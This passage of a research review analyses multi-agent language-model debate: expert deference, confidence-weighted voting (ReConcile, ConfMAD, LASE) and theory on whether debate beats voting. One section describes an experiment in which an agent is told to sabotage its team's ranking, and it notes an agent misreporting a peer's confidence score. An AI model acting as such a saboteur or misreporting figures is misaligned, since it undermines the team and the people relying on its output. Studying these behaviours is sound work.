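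The comparison is also stricter when the knowledge is divided. For Lost at Sea, and apparently for the other tasks, the "expert" in this version is an agent outside the team that has all the information and works alone. A team that does worse than this agent has failed to pool everything its members knew, which is different from failing to follow its best member.

### Deference and compromise

In one conversation about the moon, a team that knew who its expert was disagreed over where to rank a portable heating unit. A teammate thought it reasonable to move the unit up to 7th place. The expert refused to move it higher, explaining that they would be on the light side of the moon and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Another teammate said the expert had raised valid points and suggested 8th place as a compromise.

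Pappu and colleagues interpret such exchanges with a distinction from the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. Someone who recognises an authority can defer, letting the expert's judgment replace their own, or can treat the expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence to combine with everything else. Combining is costly when one side knows much more than the other. Suppose the expert puts an item in position $x_E$, the other $N-1$ agents put it in position $x_O$, and the team takes the average $\bar{x}$. Then

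$$|\bar{x} - x_E| = \frac{N-1}{N}\,|x_O - x_E|.$$

If a team with one expert averages its members' positions, a team of two ends up halfway from the expert's position to the others', a team of four three-quarters of the way, and a team of eight seven-eighths. Real conversations are messier, but in experiments with teams of these sizes, larger teams also fell further behind their expert on all three tasks, whether or not the expert was labelled. The correlations between team size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. The experiments only added non-experts alongside a single expert, so they don't show that larger teams do worse in general.

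To connect the losses to what agents wrote, Pappu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, read the transcripts of teams with a label and count four kinds of behavior. Two people checked a sample of 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of its decisions. The table gives the correlation between each behavior and the team's extra error, so a positive number means teams showing more of the behavior tended to do worse.

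| Behavior | NASA Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Teammates propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert holds its position | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

None of the Lost at Sea correlations is statistically significant, and the one for experts that held their position has the opposite sign from the same correlation in the other tasks.

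These are correlations across about 30 conversations per task, and compromise may not have caused the error. Teams whose members start further apart have more to compromise about, and may do worse just because they started further apart. Each task also pools teams built from different models, so if one model both compromises more and ranks items less well, the correlation would appear even if compromising did no harm. Deference is also a problematic predictor because a team that adopts the expert's ranking matches the expert by definition.

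An attempt to improve the label provides better evidence for a causal link. Pappu and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise its score. For the moon task, it produced a long set of rules under which the safest strategy is to copy the expert's ranking exactly. The average error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The new wording removed two-thirds of the gap with the expert, so wording can evidently make these agents defer much more than they otherwise would. Pappu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the bottleneck is deliberation itself and not the phrasing of the prompt.

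It did so by leaving them little to discuss. A designer who already knows which agent is the expert can skip the conversation and use that agent's answer, or give its vote more weight if the evidence is less certain. The experiment deliberately rules out both options because it tests whether agents can organise themselves. Every agent's vote counts equally, so even an expert with the right answer has to persuade its teammates.

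It is still unclear why agents prefer a middle position. Pappu and colleagues suspect the cause is the training that makes chatbots helpful and agreeable, but they didn't compare their models with versions that lack this training.

### What the 41% figure measures

Teams that were not told which member was the expert lost 6.3% to 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks, the range given in the paper's conclusion. According to the abstract, however, teams lose up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is".

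The benchmark experiments need no planted knowledge, because the models differ in strength. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, the team was GPT-5, which scored 29.0% alone, and three models that scored between 12.5% and 15.0%. The other benchmarks were MMLU Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), with 100 questions from each.

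The expert here changes from question to question. It is an agent that answered the question correctly, chosen at random if there were several. If nobody was right, it is the model with the best overall score. Pappu and colleagues measure the teams against an ideal that picks a correct agent whenever there is one. This is the same kind of upper limit as Bertalanič and Fortuna's "oracle", and it likewise gives credit for lucky guesses. The relative gap is

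$$\frac{\text{ideal} - \text{team}}{\text{ideal}}.$$

The last column below applies the formula to the teams with a label. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Team without label | Team with label | Best single model | Ideal | Published gap | Gap with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 | 14.4 | 6.5 |
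| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| HLE | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 24.2 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 20.3 | 5.1 |

For teams that knew who the expert was, the gap ranges from 3.7% to 24.2%. These teams also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and trailed it by half a point on the fifth. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about three to five points, and none of the four wins is conclusive on its own. Across all five benchmarks, the teams told who the expert was averaged 68.0% and the best single models averaged 63.8%.

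Even the teams that were not told which member was the expert compare better with their strongest model than with the ideal. They finished within two points of that model on four benchmarks and fell well behind it only on MATH-500, by 10.5 points.

The benchmark results also weaken the claim that using expertise is the main bottleneck, although the leveraging gap does dominate in the survival rankings. Teams averaged 60.8% when they weren't told who the expert was, compared with an ideal of 73.9%. Naming the expert closed 7.2 of those 13.1 points, so by the paper's own method of subtraction, slightly more than half of the shortfall came from not knowing whom to follow. That share was about four-fifths on SimpleQA and three-quarters on MATH-500.

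These results don't show that a real system could get the same gains from a label, because Pappu and colleagues needed the answer key to decide which agent to name on each question. Their optimised prompt for SimpleQA even describes the expert's first answer as "known to be correct", although on more than a third of the questions no agent had the right answer. A deployed system might know which model usually does best, but it can't know which one has just got a particular question right. If it did, it could return that agent's answer without discussion and reach the ideal score, which was about six points higher than the team's score after discussion.

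Identifying the expert helped less in plain debate. Pappu and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' procedure with these models, and labelling the expert raised the average score from 62.2% to 64.0%, roughly the level of the best single model. On HLE, debate scored 23% with the label and 26% without it.

### Do human teams do better?

Pappu and colleagues contrast their finding with how people behave, but they tested no human teams. They cite Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) and two papers by Yetton and Bottger (1982 and 1983) for the claim that human teams reach expert level once they know who the expert is. Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, report that groups discuss information more thoroughly, weight it more appropriately and generally perform better when all their members know who is an expert at what.

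*Group composition and performance* (Bottger, 1981), a thesis that Yetton supervised, used the same moon exercise to study 400 people working alone or in 70 groups. Groups did best when they weighted members by ability, which required the more expert members to do more of the talking. Performance also rose with the logarithm of group size. This seems to contradict the agents' results, but an extra person may be the best member of the group, whereas every agent that Pappu and colleagues added knew less than the expert.

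People outside the laboratory often fail in much the same way as the agents. *Expertise utilization in project teams* (Gardner, 2008) surveyed 104 accounting and consulting teams and found that members do not automatically defer to colleagues whose expertise they have correctly recognised. Gardner attributes this partly to status within the team and pressure to perform.

Finding the expert is hard for people too. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) asked 48 small groups of students to rank 12 items after an imaginary plane crash in northern Canada. They told some groups to identify their most capable member and improve on that person's ranking. Those groups still scored 6.2 points below their best member on average, and they did no better overall than groups told to collaborate. Since nobody told the students who the best member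 was, the fair comparison is with agent teams whose expert was not labelled.

The contrast "unlike human teams" is therefore broader than the human evidence supports. People in the laboratory studies that Pappu and colleagues cite made good use of a known expert, but professionals in the firms Gardner studied often didn't. A direct comparison would give human and model teams the same planted knowledge and the same label identifying the expert.

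### A saboteur in the team

An agent that won't simply adopt an expert's view may also be harder to mislead. Pappu and colleagues tested this on the two survival tasks by giving one agent the worst possible ranking and telling it to worsen the team's result. No other agent had special information. The team's error rose only slightly, whatever the team's size or mix of models, though each condition had just three runs. They suggest a trade-off, in which the agents' tendency to compromise reduces the influence of a saboteur as well as that of an expert.

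The experiment doesn't show that compromise protected the team from the saboteur. If four agents averaged their rankings, the saboteur would have a quarter of the influence, and a ranking that put the most vital items last would shift the average a lot. A majority vote gives better protection, because one hostile vote can't win. The other agents also know enough about survival to see that such a ranking is absurd, so they may have rejected it on its merits rather than compromised.

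Telling a team to copy the expert exactly is risky because the whole team then depends on the label being right. Pappu and colleagues never labelled the saboteur as the expert, so their results don't show how much worse a deferential team would do if it trusted the wrong agent.

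## Weighting votes by stated confidence: ReConcile and its successors

A team that has no answer key to identify its expert can ask each agent how confident it is and give more weight to the more confident ones. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) was an early debate system built on this idea. Later designs show the confidence scores to the debaters, combine them into one score for the whole team, or use them to decide whether to debate at all. None of these designs retrains the models.

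### How ReConcile counts votes

ReConcile brings together three different models: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2.

1. Each agent answers alone, explains its reasoning and states a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent reads all the answers, explanations and confidences. It also reads a few solved questions on which a human explanation had led one of the other models to correct a mistake, as examples of what convinces that model.
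3. Each agent revises its answer and its confidence. Discussion stops when all three agree, or after three rounds.
4. A weighted vote decides the team's answer.

The vote follows the formula

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = a],$$

where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s answer, $p_i$ is its stated confidence and $f$ is a rescaling function. For each candidate answer, the formula adds up the weights of the agents that gave it, and the answer with the largest total wins. Rescaling is there because models state high confidence in almost everything, which makes the raw numbers hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues spread them out with fixed steps:

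| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

Suppose one agent answers "yes" to a question with confidence 1.0, and the other two answer "no" with confidences 0.85 and 0.75. A majority vote gives "no" by two to one. Adding up the raw confidences also gives "no", by 1.60 to 1.00. After rescaling, the two "no" votes have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, which total 0.8, while the "yes" vote has a weight of 1.0, so the answer becomes "yes".

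The rescaling is the main reason one agent can outvote two others. With raw confidences, its confidence would have to exceed the sum of theirs, which can't happen when every agent states at least 0.5.

The steps also have a rough justification in probability. If agents answer a yes/no question independently and their confidences are accurate, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds of the agent's confidence $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, the log-odds are in the ratio 0.8 : 0.47 : 0.23, close to ReConcile's 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. But this argument depends on accurate confidences, and ReConcile applies the same steps to every model, so it can't correct for one model being more overconfident than another.

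### What the weights added

Chen and colleagues compared three voting rules on 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The ± figures are standard deviations across repeated runs on the same questions.

| Voting rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer of the most confident agent | 74.7 ± 2.1 |
| Majority vote | 77.1 ± 1.3 |
| Vote with rescaled weights | 79.0 ± 0.5 |

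Weighting votes by confidence gained about two percentage points over a majority vote. In another comparison, a majority vote scored 76% on StrategyQA and 83% on GSM8K, raw confidence weights scored 78% and 84%, and the rescaled weights scored 79% and 85%. Chen and colleagues used these scores to choose the rescaled weights over four alternatives, and both tests are also among the benchmarks they report for ReConcile, so the small lead may partly reflect how the weights were chosen.

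The weights also have few chances to change the result, because all voting rules give the same answer when the agents agree. By the third round of discussion, the agents agreed on every StrategyQA question. The 79.0% in the table matches the team's score after the second round, so the comparison probably uses answers from that round.

Using different models contributed far more to ReConcile's accuracy than using stated confidence did. When Chen and colleagues replaced Bard and Claude 2 with more copies of ChatGPT, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.2%. When they removed confidence from both the discussion and the vote, it fell only to 77.7%.

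All three models date from 2023, so the absolute scores are dated, but they compared well with the alternatives at the time. On the full StrategyQA test set, ReConcile scored 78.4%, against 72.7% for Claude 2 alone and 71.4% for plain debate. On the 100 StrategyQA questions, it scored 79.0%, against 74.7% for a vote among nine ChatGPT samples, and the two were level on GSM8K. The paper doesn't test a vote among independent samples from all three models with the same number of calls. The closest comparison is the three models' weighted vote before any discussion, which scored 74.3%, so discussion seems to have added four or five points.

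### Showing confidence to the other debaters

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, studied confidence more systematically. Their system, ConfMAD, pairs GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. The two agents answer alone, then take turns for two rounds, and each sees the other's confidence next to its reasoning. If they still disagree at the end, the system uses the more confident agent's answer.

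Lin and Hooi measured confidence either by asking the agent for a number from 0 to 100 or by calculating a score from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. They tested both measures with and without recalibration, a correction that they fitted on separate questions with known answers. The table shows the results for stated confidence, recalibrated by a method called Platt scaling. BIGGSM consists of long arithmetic problems, BIG-Bench Hard of varied reasoning tasks and MATH of competition problems. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

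| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Test | Better model alone | Debate without confidence | Raw confidence | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BIGGSM | 62.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama | MMLU | 82.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama | MATH | 60.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 76.0 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Phi-4 | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
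| Phi-4 | MMLU | 78.2 | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 73.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| | Average | 72.0 | 72.7 | 75.1 | 76.3 |

The tests have 400 to 2,000 questions each, so this evidence is much firmer than ReConcile's. Debate with recalibrated confidence beat debate without confidence in all eight comparisons, by 3.6 points on average, and beat the better model alone in seven. The exception is BIGGSM with Phi-4, where Phi-4 alone did better than the debate.

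The comparison favors ConfMAD because debate without confidence settles any remaining disagreement between the two agents by a coin flip. When Lin and Hooi used all three models together, so that a majority could form, confidence still helped, but less. They also didn't compare ConfMAD, which generates six responses per question, with a vote among six independent samples, so the table can't show that debating with confidence is worth the computation it takes.

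### Confident errors and recalibration

The main objection to these designs is that language models are overconfident. An agent that is confident but wrong can persuade its peers and also carry extra weight in the vote. In the worked example above, if the agent with confidence 1.0 is wrong, weighting overturns a correct majority. ReConcile's results hint at this problem, since choosing the most confident agent's answer did worse than an unweighted majority vote.

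Stated confidence also seems to be a weak predictor of success in longer tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' own confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of the step the agent had reached.

The usual reply is that a designer can correct overconfidence afterwards. Platt scaling, the most reliable of the three methods that Lin and Hooi tried, turns a raw score $s$ into an estimated probability of being right:

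$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \sigma(As + B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The designer collects the model's answers and confidence scores on questions with known answers, then chooses $A$ and $B$ to fit how often the model was right at each score. A score of 90 becomes about 70 if the model is right on 70% of the answers it scores at 90.

In ConfMAD, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error of the final answers from about 23 points to about 10 on average. This error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across bands of answers with similar confidence. Recalibration raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, a third of the total gain over debate without confidence. The other two-thirds came from using the raw scores. Recalibration mattered a little more for scores based on token probabilities, where it contributed about half of a 3.3-point gain. Histogram binning,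 which replaces each score with the average accuracy in its band, left the calibration error of stated confidence unchanged and lowered accuracy by a point.

Recalibration mostly helps by putting two models' confidence scores on the same scale. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU after one exchange and only one of them was right, the correct agent had the higher raw token-probability score in 27 of 99 cases, much worse than chance. In the recalibrated debates, it had the higher score in 100 of 174 cases, slightly better than chance.

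Platt scaling can't separate a model's confident errors from its confident correct answers. As long as $A$ is positive, the curve rises steadily and preserves the order of the raw scores, and two answers with the same raw score get the same corrected score. If an agent says 90 every time, its recalibrated score on every question is its average accuracy. That score carries no information about the question at hand, so a designer might as well weight the agent by its past record. A better signal for individual questions would have to come from a different measure of confidence, or from training the model to judge its own answers.

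### Do agents use the scores they see?

Some of ConfMAD's gain must come from the debate itself, not just from the rule that picks the final answer. Lin and Hooi report each agent's accuracy at the end of the debate, before that rule is applied. With recalibrated stated confidence, individual accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, from an average of 72.4% to 75.6%. It also rose in all 16 with scores based on token probabilities, which the agents don't state, so the improvement isn't simply due to asking a model to consider how sure it is.

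It is less clear that the agents used the confidence scores. In the confidence conditions, Lin and Hooi told agents to pay special attention to the scores and to examine low-scoring answers further. That instruction might make an agent more careful whatever the scores are. A good test would keep the prompt and shuffle the scores, but Lin and Hooi didn't run one.

One of their sample debates shows why an agent's own account isn't enough. The question was which crops people grew at Yangshao sites in prehistoric China. GPT-4o-mini chose an option that included maize, with a confidence of 71. Llama objected, with a confidence of 85, that maize comes from the Americas, which was a good enough reason to switch by itself. GPT-4o-mini did switch, but it later cited Llama's "high confidence score of 92", a number that doesn't appear among Llama's scores in the printed debate.

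On average, confidence scores were somewhat related to which agent corrected the other. When Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, its average opening confidence was 81.0, against 71.6 for GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini corrected Phi-4, GPT-4o-mini was the more confident, by 72.5 to 68.0. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, GPT-4o-mini was more confident on average whichever agent made the correction. These patterns would also appear if the more confident agent tended to have better arguments.

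Other experiments found no benefit from displaying confidence. In ReConcile, a majority vote scored 77.1% when agents saw one another's confidence and 77.7% when they didn't, though a test of only 100 questions could have missed a small benefit. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they showed confidence to agents solving logic puzzles. So confidence-aware prompts can improve a debate, but these experiments don't establish that agents weigh the scores sensibly.

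### Combining two agents' confidence

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) asked how confident a pair of agents should be in its joint answer, which matters when a system can pass doubtful questions to a person. They tested 30 pairings of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five tasks, including college-level MMLU questions, yes/no reading questions and hate speech detection.

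In their main method, two agents answer, exchange reasoning once and answer again. Each agent keeps its opening answer unless the exchange raised its confidence by more than a set threshold. The method then combines the two surviving confidences, $c_1$ and $c_2$, through their log-odds $\ell_i = \ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$:

$$c = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(w(\ell_1 + \ell_2)\big) & \text{if the agents agree} \\ \sigma\big(w\,|\ell_1 - \ell_2|\big) & \text{if they disagree.} \end{cases}$$

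If the agents disagree, the more confident agent's answer wins. With $w = 1$, the formula treats the agents as independent, so two agents that agree, each with confidence 0.8, produce a joint confidence of 0.94. But agents that have read each other's reasoning, and probably learned from similar data, are not independent. Elahi and colleagues therefore fitted $w$ on validation questions and got a median of 0.65, which lowers the joint confidence in this example to 0.86.

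This discount makes the team's confidence better calibrated, reducing average calibration error from 11.2 to 6.3 points for stated confidence. It doesn't make the team's answers more accurate, because multiplying both log-odds by the same number never changes which answer wins.

The combined scores were also better at ranking answers. If a system discards its least confident answers first, the accuracy of those that remain should rise. Averaged over every possible cut-off, accuracy was typically two points higher than when the agents debated only where they disagreed and the system used one agent's confidence. The answers themselves barely improved. The table gives the average change in F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, relative to the better single model:

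| Method | Average change over five tasks (points) |
|---|---|
| Debate on every question | −3.6 |
| Debate only when the agents disagree | +1.0 |
| Combined confidence, using token probabilities | +0.7 |
| Combined confidence, using stated confidence | +1.2 |

Elahi and colleagues also tried ConfMAD's final rule by itself, taking the more confident agent's answer after a debate in which neither agent had seen any confidence scores. With stated confidence, the rule averaged −3.4 points, almost the same as debate without it. This suggests that choosing the more confident debater at the end is not enough, though it doesn't test ConfMAD as a whole.

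Most of the benefit also seems not to need a debate. When Elahi and colleagues combined the confidences of the two opening answers, with no exchange, they ranked answers nearly as well as with the full method. The full method's median advantage was 0.08 points with token probabilities, which is not significant, and 0.45 with stated confidence. On these figures, combining the scores accounts for nearly all the benefit, although the paper describes the combination and the exchange with its threshold as complementary.

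### Using confidence to decide whether to debate

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, use confidence to avoid unnecessary debates. In their system, LASE, one agent acts as leader and answers alone. The system then looks at the tokens $w_k$ that make up the answer and calls for help if

$$\min_k \log p(w_k) < \tau_{p} \quad \text{or} \quad \max_k H_k > \tau_h.$$

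Here $p(w_k)$ is the probability the model gave to a token, $H_k$ is the entropy at that point (how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens), and the two $\tau$s are thresholds. One doubtful token is therefore enough to make a peer challenge the answer, and the leader then revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a supportive peer contributes, and then possibly an expert. The process stops as soon as the leader's answer passes the check.

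The baselines were a single answer, a vote among seven samples, and two rounds of plain debate among three agents. These are the results on three mathematics tests. MATH-500 is a mixed selection of MATH problems, the level 5 set contains only the hardest ones, and GSM-Symbolic rewrites GSM8K problems so that memorised answers don't help.

| Model | Test | Single (%) | Vote (%) | Debate (%) | LASE (%) | Tokens, vote | Tokens, LASE |
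|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MATH-500 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 74.8 | 87.2 | 5,200 | 1,100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MATH level 5 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 7,400 | 1,800 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GSM-Symbolic | 88.4 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 93.4 | 2,600 | 400 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MATH-500 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 7,300 | 1,800 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MATH level 5 | 79.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 11,700 | 2,600 |
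| GPT-4.1-mini | GSM-Symbolic | 94.4 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 2,400 | 500 |

LASE matched or slightly beat the vote in every row while using less than a quarter of the tokens. The reduction in tokens is the more convincing result, because most of the differences in accuracy are small. With Gemini on MATH-500, LASE beat the vote by four questions out of 500. Yoa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which both methods used about the same number of tokens. A vote among five runs of LASE scored 88.0%, while the seven-sample vote scored 86.4%.

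Oddly, GPT-4.1-mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the mixed selection, which may mean that the scoring rejected some correct answers. None of the baselines has an uncertain leader try again alone, so the table can't show how much the peers' advice contributed.

The check identifies risky answers. Yoa and colleagues pooled 2,000 answers to MATH-500 questions from the two models. An answer was right 50.9% of the time when its least likely token had a probability below 0.5, and 85.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.99. About one in seven answers in this most confident group was still wrong, and LASE returns those errors without debate unless the entropy check catches them.

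## Training models to state and use calibrated confidence

Choi and colleagues' martingale theorem shows that agents that only count one another's answers gain nothing on average from further rounds, so any scheme that weights agents by their confidence has to improve on simple counting. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that confidence-weighted counting can do so. They also train models to state their confidence more accurately and to use other agents' confidence when revising. Their theorem assumes that confidence tracks correctness, which is in doubt. In their experiments, the trained agents clearly beat plain debate, but their small lead over a majority vote comes from an uneven comparison.

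### Agents that only count

In the counting model, an agent keeps a tally of support for each possible answer and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its tally. For example, five identical agents might each start with a tally of 2 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer, which is its probability of giving that answer, is then 0.40. Every agent then sees all five answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching tally for each answer.

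On average, two of the five answers are right, which brings the tallies to 4 and 6 and leaves the belief at 0.40. In a single debate, the belief can rise to 0.60 if four answers happen to be right, or fall to 0.20 if none is. These rises and falls cancel out on average because the agents learn only from answers that their own beliefs produced.

The theorem assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, including itself. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition. In a mixed team, individual agents' expected beliefs can change. Suppose an agent with tallies of 4 to 1 debates two agents with tallies of 2 to 3. After one round, the strong agent's expected belief falls from 0.80 to 0.70, while the weak agents' rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The team's average stays at 0.53. Choi and colleagues show that this average is also a martingale,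 as long as all agents see one another and their tallies are the same size.

Debate can change how often the group's vote is right even when it doesn't change the average belief. The opening answers are independent, but after one exchange all the agents share the same tallies, so an unlucky set of opening answers affects everyone. On a question with two options, five agents who each have a belief of 0.60 in the correct answer get the opening vote right 68.3% of the time. After a round of counting, their average belief is still 0.60, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. If they start at 0.40, the vote instead improves from 31.7% to 33.3%.

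The model therefore predicts that debate slightly lowers accuracy on questions that agents usually get right and slightly raises it on those they usually get wrong. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern across 62 datasets, with plain debate tending to help more on the harder ones. They attribute this to the greater variety of opening answers on hard questions.

### How well the model fits real debates

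Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds of plain debate. They describe the results as "essentially flat", which fits some benchmarks better than others. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 79% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, but its accuracy on formal logic questions from MMLU fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

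The curves also start at round 1, which this paper counts as the round after the first exchange. A single Qwen answer to an arithmetic question was right 81.4% of the time, but the average at round 1 was 54.0%. On GSM8K, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. Much of the drop in accuracy on these two tests therefore seems to have happened before the flat stretch began. Some of it may come from answers that the scoring program failed to read. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with an older method of extracting answers, the majority vote dropped from 94.0% to 67.0%, which reversed the comparison and put debate ahead.

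A more direct test of the theorem ran the next round five times from the same set of answers and averaged the results. It used formal logic questions, two models, and a version of debate in which each agent read only some of the other agents' answers. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

Even a perfectly flat line would not prove that agents just count, because agents that read arguments closely but accept good and bad ones equally often would produce the same line.

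The theorem suggests that debate needs a mechanism that favours right answers. In one experiment, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average over seven benchmarks to 82.9% after five rounds, compared with 76.9% from voting, but it requires the answer key. Choi and colleagues then used the previous round's majority in place of the key. In one variant, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In another, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised the average for two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, slightly below voting. These two variants make agents follow the majority more, and they mainly recover the accuracy that debate had lost relative to voting.

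### A model in which debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different model of what agents learn. They study panels of models that act as judges, for example by grading answers or checking facts. Each agent tries to infer a "latent concept" $\theta$, roughly the right way to understand the task. After reading the task $x$ and the responses $z_1,\dots,z_n$, its belief in each concept follows Bayes' rule:

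$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

A response counts for more here if it is much more probable under one concept than under the others. Suppose four responses each favor a wrong concept over the right one by 2 to 1, and a fifth favors the right one by 20 to 1. Together they favor the right concept by $20/2^4$, or 1.25 to 1, even though the right concept would lose a vote by four to one.

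According to Hu and colleagues' main theorem, debate is right more often than a vote among the opening answers if at least one opening response, the "seed", fits the right concept better than any other concept. But a seed isn't enough. If the fifth response in the example favored the right concept by only 2 to 1, the combined odds would be 8 to 1 against it, and the agents would have done better with five uninformative responses. This also contradicts a companion theorem that a set of responses containing a seed always leads to better answers in the next round than a set without one. That can hold only if the other responses in the two sets are comparable.

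The model also assumes that the agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if agents copy or refer to one another or share strong biases. Debating agents refer to one another in every round after the first, so later responses partly repeat evidence the agents have already counted.

Yoa and colleagues regard the two theories as compatible. They say debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when a correct seed is present. But the counting model has correct seeds too. In the five-agent example, two opening answers are right on average, and the belief still doesn't move. The theories disagree about whether a right response influences its readers more than a wrong one does. The counting model rules this out, while the Bayesian one allows it whenever agents can recognise a well-founded response. The evidence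 from GPT-4o and the logic puzzles leaves it doubtful that many language models can. Confidence scores might also give right answers more influence.

### What confidence-weighted counting can prove

Zhu and colleagues keep the counting model but let each answer add its confidence $w_j$ to the tally instead of 1. If an agent's tally is $\alpha$ for the right answer and $A$ in total, its new belief is

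$$p' = \frac{\alpha + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[a_j \text{ is right}]}{A + \sum_j w_j}.$$

The table applies this to the five agents with tallies of 2 and 3, using the average outcome of two right answers and three wrong ones.

| Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Calculation | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2 + 2.0) / (5 + 5.0) | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | (2 + 1.6) / (5 + 3.1) | 0.44 |
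| 0.5 | 0.8 | (2 + 1.0) / (5 + 3.4) | 0.36 |

Averaging over every possible set of five answers gives the same beliefs to two decimal places.

Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers the middle row. If confidence is positively correlated with correctness, the belief becomes a submartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is at least as high as its current one. The last row shows that the same procedure makes agents worse when the correlation is negative. The theorem therefore shows only that confidence helps if it is informative. Designers can't safely assume that it is for untrained models, because in some of ConfMAD's debates the agent that was wrong usually had the higher raw confidence score.

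The theorem also needs a slightly stronger assumption than the one it states, because the proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Suppose right answers have weight 1 half the time and 0.01 otherwise, while wrong answers always have weight 0.5. Right answers then have slightly more weight on average, as the theorem requires, but the expected belief falls from 0.400 to about 0.396. The result holds if, at every confidence level, right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed it, and more likely at some level. This gap matters much less than whether confidence is informative at all.

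### How the training works

The agents are copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024. Each agent ends its response with a confidence score from 0 to 10. The system takes an ordinary majority vote on the final answer, so confidence can affect the result only through the agents' revisions. ReConcile, by contrast, rescales confidences in the final vote.

1. The model learns the format from 5,000 questions. Its target confidences come from how consistently it answers when sampled repeatedly.
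2. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 hard questions improves its stated confidence. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.
3. A further stage of reinforcement learning teaches it to revise. The model sees the answers, reasoning and confidences from the previous round and earns a reward for its new response.

The confidence reward, apart from a scaling factor, is

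$$r = z\ln w + (1-z)\ln(1-w),$$

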